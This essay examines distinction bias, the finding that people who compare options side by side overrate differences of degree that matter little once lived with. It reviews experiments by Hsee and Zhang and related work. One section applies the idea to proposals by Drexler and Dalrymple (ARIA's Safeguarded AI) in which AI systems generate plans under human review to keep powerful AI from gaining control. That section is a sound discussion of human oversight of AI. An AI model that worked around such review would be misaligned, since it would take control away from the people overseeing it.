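# Distinction bias: does comparing proposed futures side by side exaggerate differences that hardly matter once lived in?

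## Judging options together and judging them one at a time

Distinction bias is a proposed error in which people who compare options side by side expect differences of degree between them to matter more than they will to someone who lives with only one. For example, a house hunter might tour two houses in an afternoon and pay much more for the one with the larger kitchen, then cook in it for twenty years without ever comparing it with the other. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang named the bias in 2004. Other researchers argue that comparison improves judgment.

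The theory builds on the earlier idea that people may value the same thing differently when they see it next to an alternative than when they see it alone. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) use the term joint evaluation for judging two or more options together, and separate evaluation for judging one option without the alternatives in view. Most car buyers judge jointly because they compare several cars before deciding, while academics mostly judge research projects separately, taking them on one at a time.

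Joint and separate evaluation are two ends of a continuum, and most decisions fall somewhere between them. A house hunter who has rejected everything on the market and is waiting for new listings sees one house at a time, but she remembers the ones she rejected. Evaluation is purely separate only when each person sees a single option and knows nothing of the others. Most of the experiments test the extremes, which makes the effect easy to see but leaves some doubt about its size in everyday decisions that mix the two.

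### The programmer study

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) tested whether judging options together or one at a time can by itself reverse a preference. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and wanted to hire a programmer to work in a language called KY, for between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. Both candidates had computer science degrees from the students' own university. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs in the past two years. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Some students saw both candidates and named a salary for each, while the rest saw only one and named a salary for that candidate.

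Hsee and colleagues report that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with high grades $31,200. Among students who saw only one, the candidate with high grades got the higher average offer, $32,700 against $26,800. This result differs from older findings on inconsistent preferences because every student answered the same question, in dollars of salary, and only the number of candidates they saw changed. The older findings compared answers to different questions, as when people choose one of two gambles and then put a higher selling price on the other.

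Students who saw both candidates valued the experienced programmer $2,000 higher, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .1). Among students who saw only one candidate, the programmer with high grades was valued $5,900 higher, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < .001). The experienced programmer was valued $6,400 lower when seen alone than when seen with the other candidate, while the one with high grades was valued $1,500 higher. The study is therefore strong evidence that seeing options together or separately changes how much people value them, but weaker evidence that people who can compare firmly prefer experience to grades.

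A companion experiment in the same paper has the opposite weakness. 116 students priced second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and no defects. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the undamaged one, but the difference again reached only p = .1. In both experiments, the shift in preference between seeing both options and seeing one was highly significant.

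### Evaluability

Hsee's explanation is based on evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell how good a value is when she sees it alone. Students know what a 4.9 or a 3.0 average means, but few could say whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot. Hsee checked this by asking the students who saw one candidate how clear an idea they had of each figure, on a scale from 1 to 4. Grades scored 3.7 and KY experience 2.1. On this account, students who see one candidate set the salary by grades and give the number of programs almost no weight. When they see 70 next to 10, the gap in experience is obvious, so it affects the salary.

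Whether something is hard to evaluate depends on what the judge knows. She can know a figure precisely and still be unable to tell whether it is good. For example, a traveller who learns that a hotel room in a foreign country costs $50 cannot tell whether the room is a bargain without some idea of local prices.

Hsee and colleagues tested this with 294 students, who rated a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam. Some knew nothing about the range of scores, some knew the average was 1,250, and some knew the scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400. The average ratings were as follows.

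| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average (1,250) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and the best | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no information, their ratings of the worst and best scores did not differ reliably. In the middle row, students who knew only the average used it as a reference point, a neutral value with good scores above it and bad scores below. They rated 1,200 much like 1,100 and 1,400 much like 1,300, but they rated 1,300 much higher than 1,200. A person judging one score alone may therefore hardly register a 100-point difference when both scores lie on the same side of neutral, while a person who sees both scores together will easily notice it. Hsee and Zhang's later argument concerns differences of this kind.

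If evaluability drives the reversals, making the obscure figure easier to interpret should remove them. Hsee tested this with two CD players that hold several discs at once. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of .003 percent, and the other held 20 and had a rating of .01 percent. All 202 students learned that lower distortion means better sound. Those who saw both players offered more for the one with cleaner sound ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the one with larger capacity ($256 against $212). Other students also learned that most players on the market have ratings between .002 and .012 percent. Among these students, the reversal disappeared, as those who saw only one player offered $222 for the one with cleaner sound and $177 for the one with larger capacity.

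This is better support than the programmer study, since Hsee changed one piece of information and kept the products the same. The hint had its effect even though the students' self-rated understanding of the distortion rating rose only from 1.98 to 2.53 on the four-point scale, well below the 3.2 or so for disc capacity.

Evaluability may not explain every reversal. In an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people played a homeowner in a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75 percent preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When others rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent found the equal split more acceptable. Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed that comparing options favours what people think they should care about (here, the money), while judging them one at a time gives more weight to what they want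 (not to come off worse than the neighbour). Hsee and colleagues accept that this could account for conflicts between money and fairness. But they object that it is often hard to say in advance which feature is the "should" and which the "want", as with grades and programming experience, and that the proposal does not explain why a fact about distortion ratings would eliminate a reversal.

### Why a reversal does not show who is wrong

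These results are not a case against either mode, and separating three meanings of "utility" helps explain why. Decision utility is the weight an outcome gets when people choose. Predicted utility is how good people expect the outcome to feel, and experienced utility is how good it does feel to the person living with it. Suppose the house hunter bids $20,000 more for a house with a garden. The extra money reflects the garden's decision utility. She may bid it because she expects to enjoy long summer evenings outdoors, which is the garden's predicted utility. If she then sits in the garden twice a year, its experienced utility is small, whatever she paid.

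Salary offers and product prices measure decision utility. In the programmer study no firm hired anyone, so nobody can check which candidate wrote better code. The reversal shows that the two sets of judges cannot both have followed one fixed ranking of the candidates, but it doesn't show which set was wrong, or whether both were. The students who saw both candidates may have been right, because only they could tell that 70 programs is a lot, or they may have given the program count too much weight because the contrast was so obvious.

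The CD player study raises the same problem more sharply. Telling students the usual range of distortion brought their judgments of a single player into line with those of students who compared players. This suggests that comparison helped, but the prices in the study don't show whether an owner at home would hear the difference between .003 and .01 percent distortion. Calling either way of judging mistaken requires a standard outside both, such as a measure of how people feel once they own the product.

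A person deciding which of two options to accept is, as Hsee and colleagues put it, "inevitably" in joint evaluation. Once she has chosen, she usually has one house, one job or one CD player in front of her, and the alternative fades. People therefore tend to choose in something close to joint evaluation and live with the result in something close to separate evaluation. They remember what they turned down and can see what the neighbours have, though, and how much such memories keep them comparing in daily life is an empirical question.

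### When an AI system proposes and people choose

In all of these examples the chooser could imagine living with the result. Now suppose that an AI system draws up several plans for a new district of a city, a small group of reviewers judges or ranks them and picks one, and other people, the inhabitants, then live in it. The reviewers see every plan but don't live in the district, while the inhabitants see only the chosen plan and, unlike the house hunter, did not choose it themselves. Two researchers have proposed arrangements roughly like this as a way to get useful work from powerful AI systems without giving them control, and they give the human choosers rather different jobs.

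Eric Drexler proposes replacing a single AI agent that both plans and acts with what he calls an open agency. Many generative models produce competing proposals for a task, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and a varied set of critics helps to select among them. His original account is vague about who makes the final selection, but in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) he says that people do, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems and discuss the options. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he models the arrangement on human institutions in which planning teams generate alternatives and "decision-makers compare and choose", and he adds that the AI advisers should clarify the trade-offs. Drexler's design therefore has people evaluate several plans jointly, with advisers whose job includes pointing out how the plans differ.

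*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which David Dalrymple posted as davidad in December 2022, describes a system in which people say what they want before they see a plan. AI services first help human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Other AI services help them express their wishes in the formal language of a shared model of the world. An algorithm then works out how much each stakeholder would gain from each possible policy and picks a compromise that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. People then read reports on that one policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide by some form of vote whether to deploy it. Dalrymple chose this design partly because he distrusts unaided human judgment. In the discussion below the post, he calls the informal ways in which people evaluate outcomes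 "buggy and inconsistent", including across scenarios that ought to be equivalent. A reversal between joint and separate evaluation is a good example of this inconsistency.

Dalrymple has since marked the post as largely outdated, and the work has moved to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) invites research proposals on ways for groups of stakeholders to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Nora Ammann, revised its thesis but kept that aim, although she now considers timely international agreement on the programme's original safety checks less likely. In this version, people judge rules and risk thresholds more than finished plans. But someone still has to decide whether a threshold is good or bad,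 and a risk of one in ten thousand is about as hard to evaluate alone as 70 programs in KY.

Drexler's reviewers weigh several plans against each other, while reviewers in Dalrymple's original scheme weigh one plan against the world as it would otherwise go. Both judge options jointly, on behalf of people who will mostly not be comparing anything. The question is whether, and under what conditions, the reviewers would give too much weight to differences that hardly matter to the inhabitants. If they would, the harm could go beyond a few wasted resources, because a reviewer may give up something the inhabitants would have felt every day for an advantage that nobody will notice.

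## The case that comparison exaggerates small differences

A preference reversal cannot show which way of judging went wrong. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang asked people who could compare several options to predict how happy each would make them. They then asked other people, who had only one of the options, how happy they were with it. If the predictions don't match those reports, the people who compared were wrong about something. Hsee and Zhang's theory explains why such predictions should go wrong and which ones should be about right.

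Hsee and Zhang begin with two dilemmas. A woman has two job offers, an interesting one at $60,000 a year and a tedious one at $70,000. A man lives in a 3,000-square-foot house within walking distance of his work. He could move, for the same price, to a 4,000-square-foot house an hour's drive away. Hsee and Zhang suspect that people in these positions may choose the money and the space, and be less happy as a result.

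### Two curves

The theory starts from the mismatch between choosing among alternatives and living with one outcome. Hsee and Zhang add that people often compare alternatives when predicting their feelings, too. Even a buyer who sees only one house is likely to compare it with her present home and think how much better she would feel with higher ceilings and a bigger kitchen. For the theory to apply, she only has to compare less after moving in than she did while choosing.

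Comparison changes how judgments respond as an attribute gets better. Imagine a graph with the size of a house along the bottom and how good that size seems up the side. People who see several sizes together can easily tell them apart, so every increase makes the house seem better and the curve is steep and smooth. A person who sees one size alone usually can't tell exactly how good it is, but she can tell whether it is good or bad by whether it is above or below her reference point. Her curve is close to a step, nearly flat on both sides of the reference point and steep at that point. Students who knew only a foreign applicant's average exam score gave ratings that roughly followed this shape.

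Finally, people who compare do not account for the comparison ending. They use the steep curve to predict how they will feel, although their experience will follow the flat one.

Write J(x) for how good a value x seems in joint evaluation and S(x) for how good it seems in separate evaluation. Someone comparing two values, x₁ and a better one x₂, expects a difference of J(x₂) − J(x₁). People who live with one or the other will differ by S(x₂) − S(x₁). The comparer overpredicts whenever

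J(x₂) − J(x₁) > S(x₂) − S(x₁),

that is, whenever the joint curve rises more than the separate curve between the two values. Suppose the reference point is zero. The values 2 and 4 both lie on the flat upper part of the separate curve, so comparison exaggerates the difference between them. Between −1 and 1 the separate curve makes its jump, and there comparison need not exaggerate anything.

So people should overpredict the effect of quantitative differences, which are between two good values or two bad ones, and be roughly right about qualitative differences, where one value is good and the other bad. They will exaggerate how much happier they would be winning $4,000 in a casino than winning $2,000, but are unlikely to exaggerate the difference between winning $1,000 and losing $1,000. In the job example, the difference in pay is quantitative and the difference between interesting and tedious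 work is qualitative. Hsee and Zhang also allow that people may underpredict the effect of a qualitative difference if the two values are close together compared with the others shown.

Whether a difference is qualitative depends on the two values and on the person judging them, and even two numbers can differ qualitatively. An investor who knows that the market returned 11 percent on average will feel that 2 percent is bad and 20 percent is good, even though both are gains. Similarly, the difference between $60,000 and $70,000 would be qualitative for someone whose reference point is $65,000. Allowing for reference points makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, since a defender could explain almost any result afterwards by moving the reference point. Hsee and Zhang mostly avoid this problem by testing cases where the line between good and bad is obvious in advance.

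Reliance on feeling is another reason to expect a flat curve in daily life. Hsee and Zhang note that people who react by feeling rather than by calculation are less sensitive to amounts, and *When is more better* (2005) lists reliance on feeling, low evaluability and separate evaluation as three sources of this insensitivity. A buyer with a spreadsheet multiplies square feet but probably doesn't do so during an ordinary evening at home.

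### Eighty copies of a poem book

In their first study, Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students at a large university in the American Midwest to imagine that they loved writing poems and were trying to sell a book of their poems on campus. One group read four scenarios, in which nobody, 80 people, 160 people or 240 people had bought the book so far. Hsee and Zhang encouraged this group to compare the scenarios and asked how happy they would be in each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each rated a single scenario on the same scale. Selling nothing is plainly bad, while the other three results differ only in how good they are. The average ratings were as follows.

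| Copies sold | Students who saw all four scenarios | Students who saw one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the scenarios predicted a difference of 5.20 points between 80 and 240 copies (8.54 minus 3.34). Among students who saw only one scenario, the difference was 0.72 points (7.86 minus 7.14), which could easily be chance. Comparison therefore made the difference look about seven times as large. Between no copies and 80, comparison made the difference look smaller. The students who compared predicted a difference of 1.68 points, while the difference among those who saw one scenario was 4.96 points, about three times as large.

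The total gain in happiness from no copies to 240 was fairly similar in the two groups, at 6.88 points for students who compared scenarios and 5.68 for those who saw only one. The groups differed more in how that gain was distributed. Among students who saw one scenario, nearly nine-tenths of it came with the first 80 copies, while among students who compared, about three-quarters came with the next 160. Hsee and Zhang had expected comparison to exaggerate the effect of the last 160 copies. For the first 80, they had expected only that it would not exaggerate, so the large underprediction there goes beyond what their theory required.

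Selling 80 copies looks poor next to selling 240, and students who compared them rated it 3.34, well on the unhappy side of the scale. Students who knew only that 80 people had bought their poems rated it 7.14. The comparison could lead a poet to give up a year of evenings to get from 80 buyers to 240 when, on these figures, she already had most of the happiness she was seeking.

There are at least two reasons to be careful with the numbers. A person rating four scenarios on a nine-point scale will naturally spread her answers out, so the comparing students may have been ranking the scenarios more than predicting their feelings. Also, nobody told these students to imagine selling 80 copies without knowing about the other possibilities, so some may have predicted how they would feel about 80 copies if they had 240 in mind, as Hsee and Zhang concede. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due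 to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) found the pattern again in another sample, although FORRT's replication atlas records its results overall as mixed.

### Reading ten words or twenty-five

The poets were imaginary, so Hsee and Zhang next used tasks that people could do on the spot. The four tasks were to read a list of 25 negative words (such as "hatred" and "loss"), 10 negative words, 10 positive words (such as "love" and "win"), or 25 positive words. They divided 360 students into nine groups. One group heard about all four tasks, compared them and predicted how they would feel after each. Four groups each did one of the tasks and then rated how they felt. The remaining four groups each heard about one task and predicted how they would feel after it, without doing it.

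Students who compared the lists expected to feel unhappier after reading 25 negative words than after 10 (3.33 against 4.00 on the nine-point scale), and happier after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who did the reading felt about the same after 25 negative words as after 10 (4.64 against 4.62) and, if anything, slightly worse after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.27 against 6.69). But the comparing students were almost exactly right about the difference in kind, between 10 negative words and 10 positive ones. They predicted a gap of 2.03 points, and the readers reported 2.07.

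The four groups who made predictions about a single task matter most for the argument. Their predictions were much the same as the feelings reported by students who did one task. Neither set of students had the alternatives in view, and both gave different answers from the group that compared the tasks. The comparison group's error therefore seems to come from predicting with other options in view, and lack of experience does not explain it.

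The amounts are small, as one would expect from a minute or so of reading. Groups of about 40 people can also miss a modest effect, so the extra 15 words may still have made some difference. For the positive lists, the published shortfall of 0.42 points and t value of 1.23 imply a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. The longer list may therefore have helped by up to a quarter of a point, but the 0.70-point gain that students who compared the lists expected is outside the plausible range.

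### Differences that people can judge without comparing

Hsee and Zhang then repeated the poem-book study, replacing the number of copies sold with the grade a professor had given the book: A, B, C or D. This time, students who saw all four grades and students who saw only one gave almost the same ratings.

Students have lived with grades for years and know how good a B is without seeing an A beside it, so the separate curve is as steep as the joint one and comparison doesn't exaggerate the differences. By contrast, very few people know how many copies a student's poems normally sell. The grades study also helps with the worry about rating scales, because it shows that students who see only one scenario will use the whole nine-point scale if they understand what the value means. The flat ratings for 80, 160 and 240 copies are therefore not an artefact of asking about one thing at a time.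 But the students who compared may still have spread their answers more than their real expectations warranted.

Hsee and Zhang think attributes like grades are the exception. They place most attributes between those that people cannot evaluate alone at all (a flat curve everywhere) and those that people can evaluate perfectly alone (a curve identical to the joint one). They did not test this judgment by sampling attributes, and it matters because the theory does not predict exaggeration when the people who will live with an outcome are experts in it.

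Knowledge may not be the only thing that lets people feel a difference of degree without a comparison. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, separate inherent preferences, which formed early in human evolution, from learned ones, which people acquired more recently. Liking a warm room is inherent, while preferring a genuine diamond to a synthetic one is learned. They draw on a winter telephone survey that asked residents of 31 Chinese cities for their current room temperature, the value of their jewellery, and how happy they were with each. Within cities, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery. Between cities, residents were happier with the temperature where rooms were warmer, but no happier with their jewellery where it was more valuable.

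Tu and Hsee think people compare themselves mostly with others in their own city. In their view, jewellery makes people happy by being better than the neighbours', but warmth makes them happy regardless of what anyone else has. The survey found only a correlation, and warm cities may differ from cold ones in other ways. If they are right, though, a few degrees in a bedroom can matter every night to someone who has never slept in a warmer or colder one, even though the difference is only quantitative. Hsee and Zhang had by then widened their account in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), which aims to specify when people are sensitive to different values of something they care about, and when they mispredict that sensitivity in themselves or others. The split between quantitative and qualitative differences is therefore best taken as a first guess about where comparison will mislead.

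### A larger chocolate with a worse task

Misprediction doesn't have to do any harm. If the woman with two job offers overestimates how much she will enjoy an extra $10,000, and the jobs are otherwise identical, she still takes the right one. The harm comes when she gives something up for it. Hsee and Zhang set out the dangerous case as a trade-off between two options:

| | Attribute on which the options differ in kind | Attribute on which they differ in degree |
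|---|---|---|
| Option A | Bad (tedious work) | More (a $70,000 salary) |
| Option B | Good (interesting work) | Less (a $60,000 salary) |

Someone comparing the options sees a clear difference in both columns and overestimates the one on the right. She may therefore choose A when she would have been happier with B.

To test this, Hsee and Zhang ran an experiment with 243 students at a large university on the east coast of China, using two tasks. In the first, students recalled a failure in their lives and wrote about it briefly while eating a 15-gram Dove chocolate. In the second, they recalled and wrote about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Students had to eat the chocolate during the task. One group compared the two tasks, chose one and did it. Two other groups were each assigned one task and didn't know about the other.

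Another group chose on behalf of other students. Hsee and Zhang told them to make these students as happy as possible, and explained that the students would get whatever was picked for them without knowing that a second option existed. This removes a doubt about the poem book study, where the students who compared may have thought they were predicting for someone who knew all the possibilities.

In both groups of choosers, 65 percent picked the failure with the large chocolate, the option that left students less happy. On a scale from −4 to +4, students assigned that option rated their overall experience at −0.71, while those assigned the success with the small chocolate rated theirs at 2.41. Choosers were also happier if they had picked the success (2.61 against 0.09).

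The choosers also predicted how people would feel about the task alone and the chocolate alone, and the people who had the experience rated both afterwards. For the group choosing on others' behalf, the predictions and ratings were as follows.

| | Predicted by choosers | Reported by those who had one option |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Recalling a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
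| Difference between the tasks | 2.71 | 4.52 |
| Large chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Small chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |
| Difference between the chocolates | 2.20 | −0.29 |

Choosers expected the large chocolate to bring far more pleasure than the small one, but it brought no more. They knew that recalling a failure would feel worse than recalling a success, but underestimated by how much. The students who chose for themselves made the same mistakes on a smaller scale. They predicted a difference of 1.29 points between the chocolates and reported one of 0.64, which could be due to chance. Hsee and Zhang suggest that the chocolates made a little more difference to these students because they had seen both and so weren't judging one entirely in isolation.

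The chocolate comparison has a confound. Everyone who got the large chocolate was writing about a failure at the time, and everyone who got the small one was writing about a success. Hsee and Zhang asked them to rate the chocolate by itself, but a bad memory may well spoil its taste. The general finding doesn't depend on the chocolates, because a difference of degree also disappeared with the word lists, which don't have this problem. The confound doesn't excuse the choosers either, since they knew that the chocolate and the task came together.

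A second oddity is that the choosers' own ratings do not add up to what they chose. Those choosing for others thought the better task was worth 2.71 points and the larger chocolate 2.20, so a simple sum favours the success. For those choosing for themselves, the sum favours it by much more, 3.13 against 1.29. Averages can hide a majority who felt differently, and people need not weigh tasks and chocolates equally. Still, the exaggerated value of the chocolate does not by itself explain why 65 percent chose the larger one, and something in the act of choosing gave the chocolate more weight than it had in the ratings.

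Lawyers decide for clients, parents for children and policymakers for the public. Economists have mostly blamed bad decisions of this kind on different tastes or hidden motives. Hsee and Zhang's choosers had no stake in the outcome and were trying to help people much like themselves, yet most of them still picked the worse option. Unlike the people they chose for, they had compared the options. A reviewer who picks a plan for a district where others will live is in much the same position.

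### Other explanations for the wrong choice

Hsee and Zhang also tested whether the people who did the task differed from the choosers only because they knew more or had got used to it. They asked the students to predict their overall experience just before they started, when they knew what they would be doing. Students who had no choice predicted −0.65 for the failure with the large chocolate and 2.52 for the success with the small one, close to what they later reported. So people could predict their experience well before having it, provided they were thinking about a single option.

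The choosers may also have predicted correctly but ignored their predictions. *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, by Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, found that people favour an option with more economic value or better specifications more often when they decide than when they predict what they will enjoy. Offered a small chocolate shaped like a heart or a large one shaped like a cockroach, most people take the cockroach, but most expect to enjoy the heart more. To find out whether the choosers in the chocolate study had done the same, Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students which option would make other people happier. Of these, 66 percent named the failure with the large chocolate, almost the same share as had chosen it.

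That is reasonable evidence that the choosers believed in what they chose. But with only 33 people, a majority of this size is barely distinguishable from an even split, and the argument depends on the match between the two percentages. The result also doesn't resolve the puzzle about the separate ratings. Hsee and Zhang point out that the causes can combine in real decisions. A person who takes the tedious job may overestimate the pleasure of the extra money, think that choosing by salary is sensible, and lose sight of what she wanted the money for.

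Perhaps the choosers were not wrong. Suppose most people slightly prefer the failure with the large chocolate, while a few strongly prefer the success. Then most would choose the failure, yet average happiness would be higher with the success. Hsee and Zhang answer that there is no reason to think the majority's preference is the weaker one, and that this doesn't explain why choosers overpredicted the effect of the chocolate but not that of the task. The size of the gap also supports them, since students who got the failure without a choice averaged below the neutral point of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with most people liking it better.

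The comparison among students who chose for themselves is weaker evidence, because those who picked the success may have differed from those who picked the failure. Choosing may also have affected their ratings. Students who chose the failure rated it 0.09, while those who had no choice rated it −0.71, and Hsee and Zhang suggest that the choosers may have been convincing themselves that they had chosen well.

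Hsee and Zhang replicated the study with different materials. Each option was a short episode of looking at a still picture while listening to a steady noise. One paired a 72-decibel noise with a picture of an ugly adult, and the other paired a 78-decibel noise with a picture of a cute baby. Both noises were unpleasant and differed in loudness, while the pictures differed in kind. The choosers sampled both episodes before deciding, so they knew what each was like. Whether choosing for themselves or for others, they preferred the quieter noise with the ugly adult. People who sat through only one episode were happier with the louder noise and the baby, and so were people who had chosen for themselves. Hsee and Zhang report the direction of these results but not the averages, so the study broadens the case but doesn't let us estimate how large the error was.

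### Do people keep comparing?

The argument depends on people largely ceasing to compare once they have what they chose. Hsee and Zhang see a sign of this in the students who chose for themselves, who had seen both options and still felt much as the others did. Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) tested this more directly in *Consuming experience*. They proposed that comparing and having an experience both take attention. A person imagining a biscuit has plenty of attention left to think about the ice cream she could have had instead, while a person eating the biscuit has less.

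In their first experiment, 45 Harvard students ate or imagined eating potato chips, after eating or imagining a better food (chocolate) or a worse one (sardines). They marked their enjoyment on a line 143 millimetres long. Students who imagined eating the chips expected to enjoy them much more after sardines (115) than after chocolate (75). Students who ate the chips enjoyed them about equally after sardines (94) and chocolate (97). The pattern also held when the chips came first, which rules out a simple mixing of flavours.

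Another version bears on the worry about rating scales. The better or worse foods sat in a corner of the room, and nobody tasted, rated or mentioned them. Students who imagined eating the chips still rated them higher with sardines and tinned haggis nearby than with chocolate bars, 90 against 56, while the ratings of students who ate them again showed no reliable difference. With no other foods to rate, the students who imagined eating could not have been spreading several ratings along a scale. They also had no alternative that the eaters lacked, because both groups had the same food in the corner.

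The eaters did compare foods under some conditions. When the other food was also chips, which are easy to compare with the chips at hand, they enjoyed the target chips more after a generic brand than after a gourmet one (99 against 75). Students who imagined eating did not foresee this. The sardines and the chocolate made no difference at the normal pace of one chip every 15 seconds, but they did affect enjoyment (108 against 75) when Morewedge and colleagues slowed the pace to one every 45 seconds, which gave the eaters time to think.

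The experiments provide some support, but it is weak. They had between 31 and 119 participants, and the crucial statistical test in each of the five gave a p-value between .026 and .05, uncomfortably close to the significance threshold. Morewedge and colleagues also warn that food may be a special case, because eating occupies the senses in a way that having a salary or a house does not, and people may compare salaries or houses far more than they compare snacks. Comparison returned when people had a similar alternative and idle attention, and living on a street of similar houses seems to offer much the same conditions.

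Hsee and Zhang offer a related explanation for three findings about money and happiness. In their summary of the research of the time, nearly everyone prefers more money to less, yet happiness had not risen over generations of growing wealth, and richer people within a society were only slightly happier than poorer ones. In their theory, people prefer more money because they compare amounts when they choose. People don't experience their income alongside their grandparents' income, so rising wealth does little for happiness across generations. Within a society, people sometimes compare themselves with a neighbour who has a better car, so wealth has a small effect. The findings fit this theory, but they also fit the older explanations that people get used to wealth and that their aspirations rise with it. The findings alone therefore can't distinguish between these explanations.

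### Choosing in the way one will live

Hsee and Zhang therefore advise people to evaluate options in the same way they will experience the result. Someone who will live with one option and no alternatives around should form an overall impression of each option by itself before turning to the next. The two researchers illustrate this rule with a man buying loudspeakers. They offer it as a conjecture, and they openly disagree with decision experts who encourage people to compare alternatives carefully. Tu and Hsee give the same advice about televisions. When the sets are side by side, screen size dominates, although all the screens are big. At home, the owner has only one screen and sees every day how well it suits the living room.

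Matching can also mean comparing more. A woman buying a dress for a party will wear it among other dresses, and the guests will compare them. She should compare dresses in the shop too, because if she judges each one on its own, she may miss the one that would have made her happiest at the party. Hsee and Zhang also make an exception for choices that aim at something other than how the result feels, such as admitting the students with the most academic potential.

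To follow the rule, a chooser has to know how much she, or the person she is choosing for, will compare later. That is easy to foresee for a party, but in most other cases she has to predict it and may be wrong. People who imagined eating chips expected to make comparisons that the eaters did not make, and missed the comparison between similar brands that the eaters did make. The amount of comparing can also change after the choice. Morewedge and colleagues recall Karl Marx's remark that a man is content with his little house until a neighbour builds a larger one. The man could not have known when he bought his house when that would happen.

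## The case that comparison shows what isolated judgment misses

Hsee and Zhang advise people to judge an option by itself, as they will live with it. That advice only works if people can tell how good an option is without comparing it to others, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they often can't. Instead, they judge by whatever is easy to evaluate, such as a torn cover, a full cup or a job candidate's sex. Much of this evidence comes from work Hsee did before he and Zhang proposed distinction bias.

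A reversal alone can't show which group of judges is right, so the argument also needs a standard independent of both groups. Only some of the experiments have such a standard.

### Reading a value with nothing beside it

Hsee and colleagues describe how people's ratings of a single value depend on what they know about the scale. If people know only that more is better, Hsee and colleagues expect them to rate every value about the same. If people also know a neutral point, ratings jump at that point and are flat on either side, a pattern that Hsee and Zhang later adopted. If people know the worst and best values, ratings rise across the whole range, more steeply when the range is narrower. Suppose two business school applicants scored 610 and 590 on the GMAT. The 20-point difference is a fifth of the range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of the range from 400 to 800, so judges who know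 the narrower range will see a larger difference.

In practice, people guess at some of what they don't know. Someone who hears that the average is 600 will suppose that 601 is barely better and 700 much better, so their ratings follow an S-shaped curve instead of jumping at the average.

The students who rated a foreign applicant without knowing anything about the range of exam scores hardly distinguished 1,100 from 1,400. Yet they had read that the exam was a good measure of a person's potential to succeed in college, which was what they had to rate. If so, the applicant with 1,400 was far more promising. The students missed a difference that bore directly on their question, so it is hard to defend their ratings as just a different, equally reasonable opinion.

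When people can't evaluate one feature of an option on its own, they rate the option on its other features. Hsee therefore predicted that if preferences reverse, people who compare the options will favour the one that is better on the feature that is hard to judge alone, while people who see only one option will give higher ratings to the one that is better on the easy feature.

Features with only two values are often the easiest to judge in isolation. An accountant has a licence or doesn't, and a vase is broken or whole, so people know whether they have the better or worse kind without seeing another. In the dictionary experiment, students could judge a torn cover this way, but few could have known whether 10,000 or 20,000 entries is a lot. Hsee and colleagues interpret the neighbours' dispute in the same way. A homeowner who hears that she will get $600 from a vacant lot can't tell whether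 that is a good settlement, but she can see that her neighbour is getting $800. That would explain why most people favoured the equal split only when they rated settlements one at a time.

The comparing group is not clearly right in either of these experiments. A music student may care how a book looks on her shelf, and a homeowner may value equal treatment more than an extra $100.

### Paying more for less

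Hsee and colleagues describe two further experiments in which that defence is much harder to make. In one, students imagined sitting on a beach by Lake Michigan and wanting ice cream. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so it rose above the rim. Students who saw drawings of both servings offered more for the 8 ounces, but among students who saw only one, those shown the 7 ounces offered more.

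The other experiment used dinnerware in a clearance sale. A set of 24 pieces had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all in good condition. A set of 40 pieces had the same 24, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. Students who compared the sets offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one set, those shown the smaller one offered more. A buyer of the larger set could throw away the nine broken pieces and still have everything in the smaller set, plus six cups and a saucer. It is hard to see what taste could justify a higher price for the smaller set. Students who saw one set probably couldn't tell whether 31 good pieces was a lot, but they could all see whether the set was complete.

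Position within a group can mislead in a similar way. Other students imagined that a friend had given them either a $45 wool scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 wool coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Those who imagined getting the scarf thought their friend was more generous. A person who sees only one gift can easily tell that it is among the most expensive scarves or the cheapest coats, but can't easily tell how generous $45 or $55 is.

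### Cases that people judge only against their own kind

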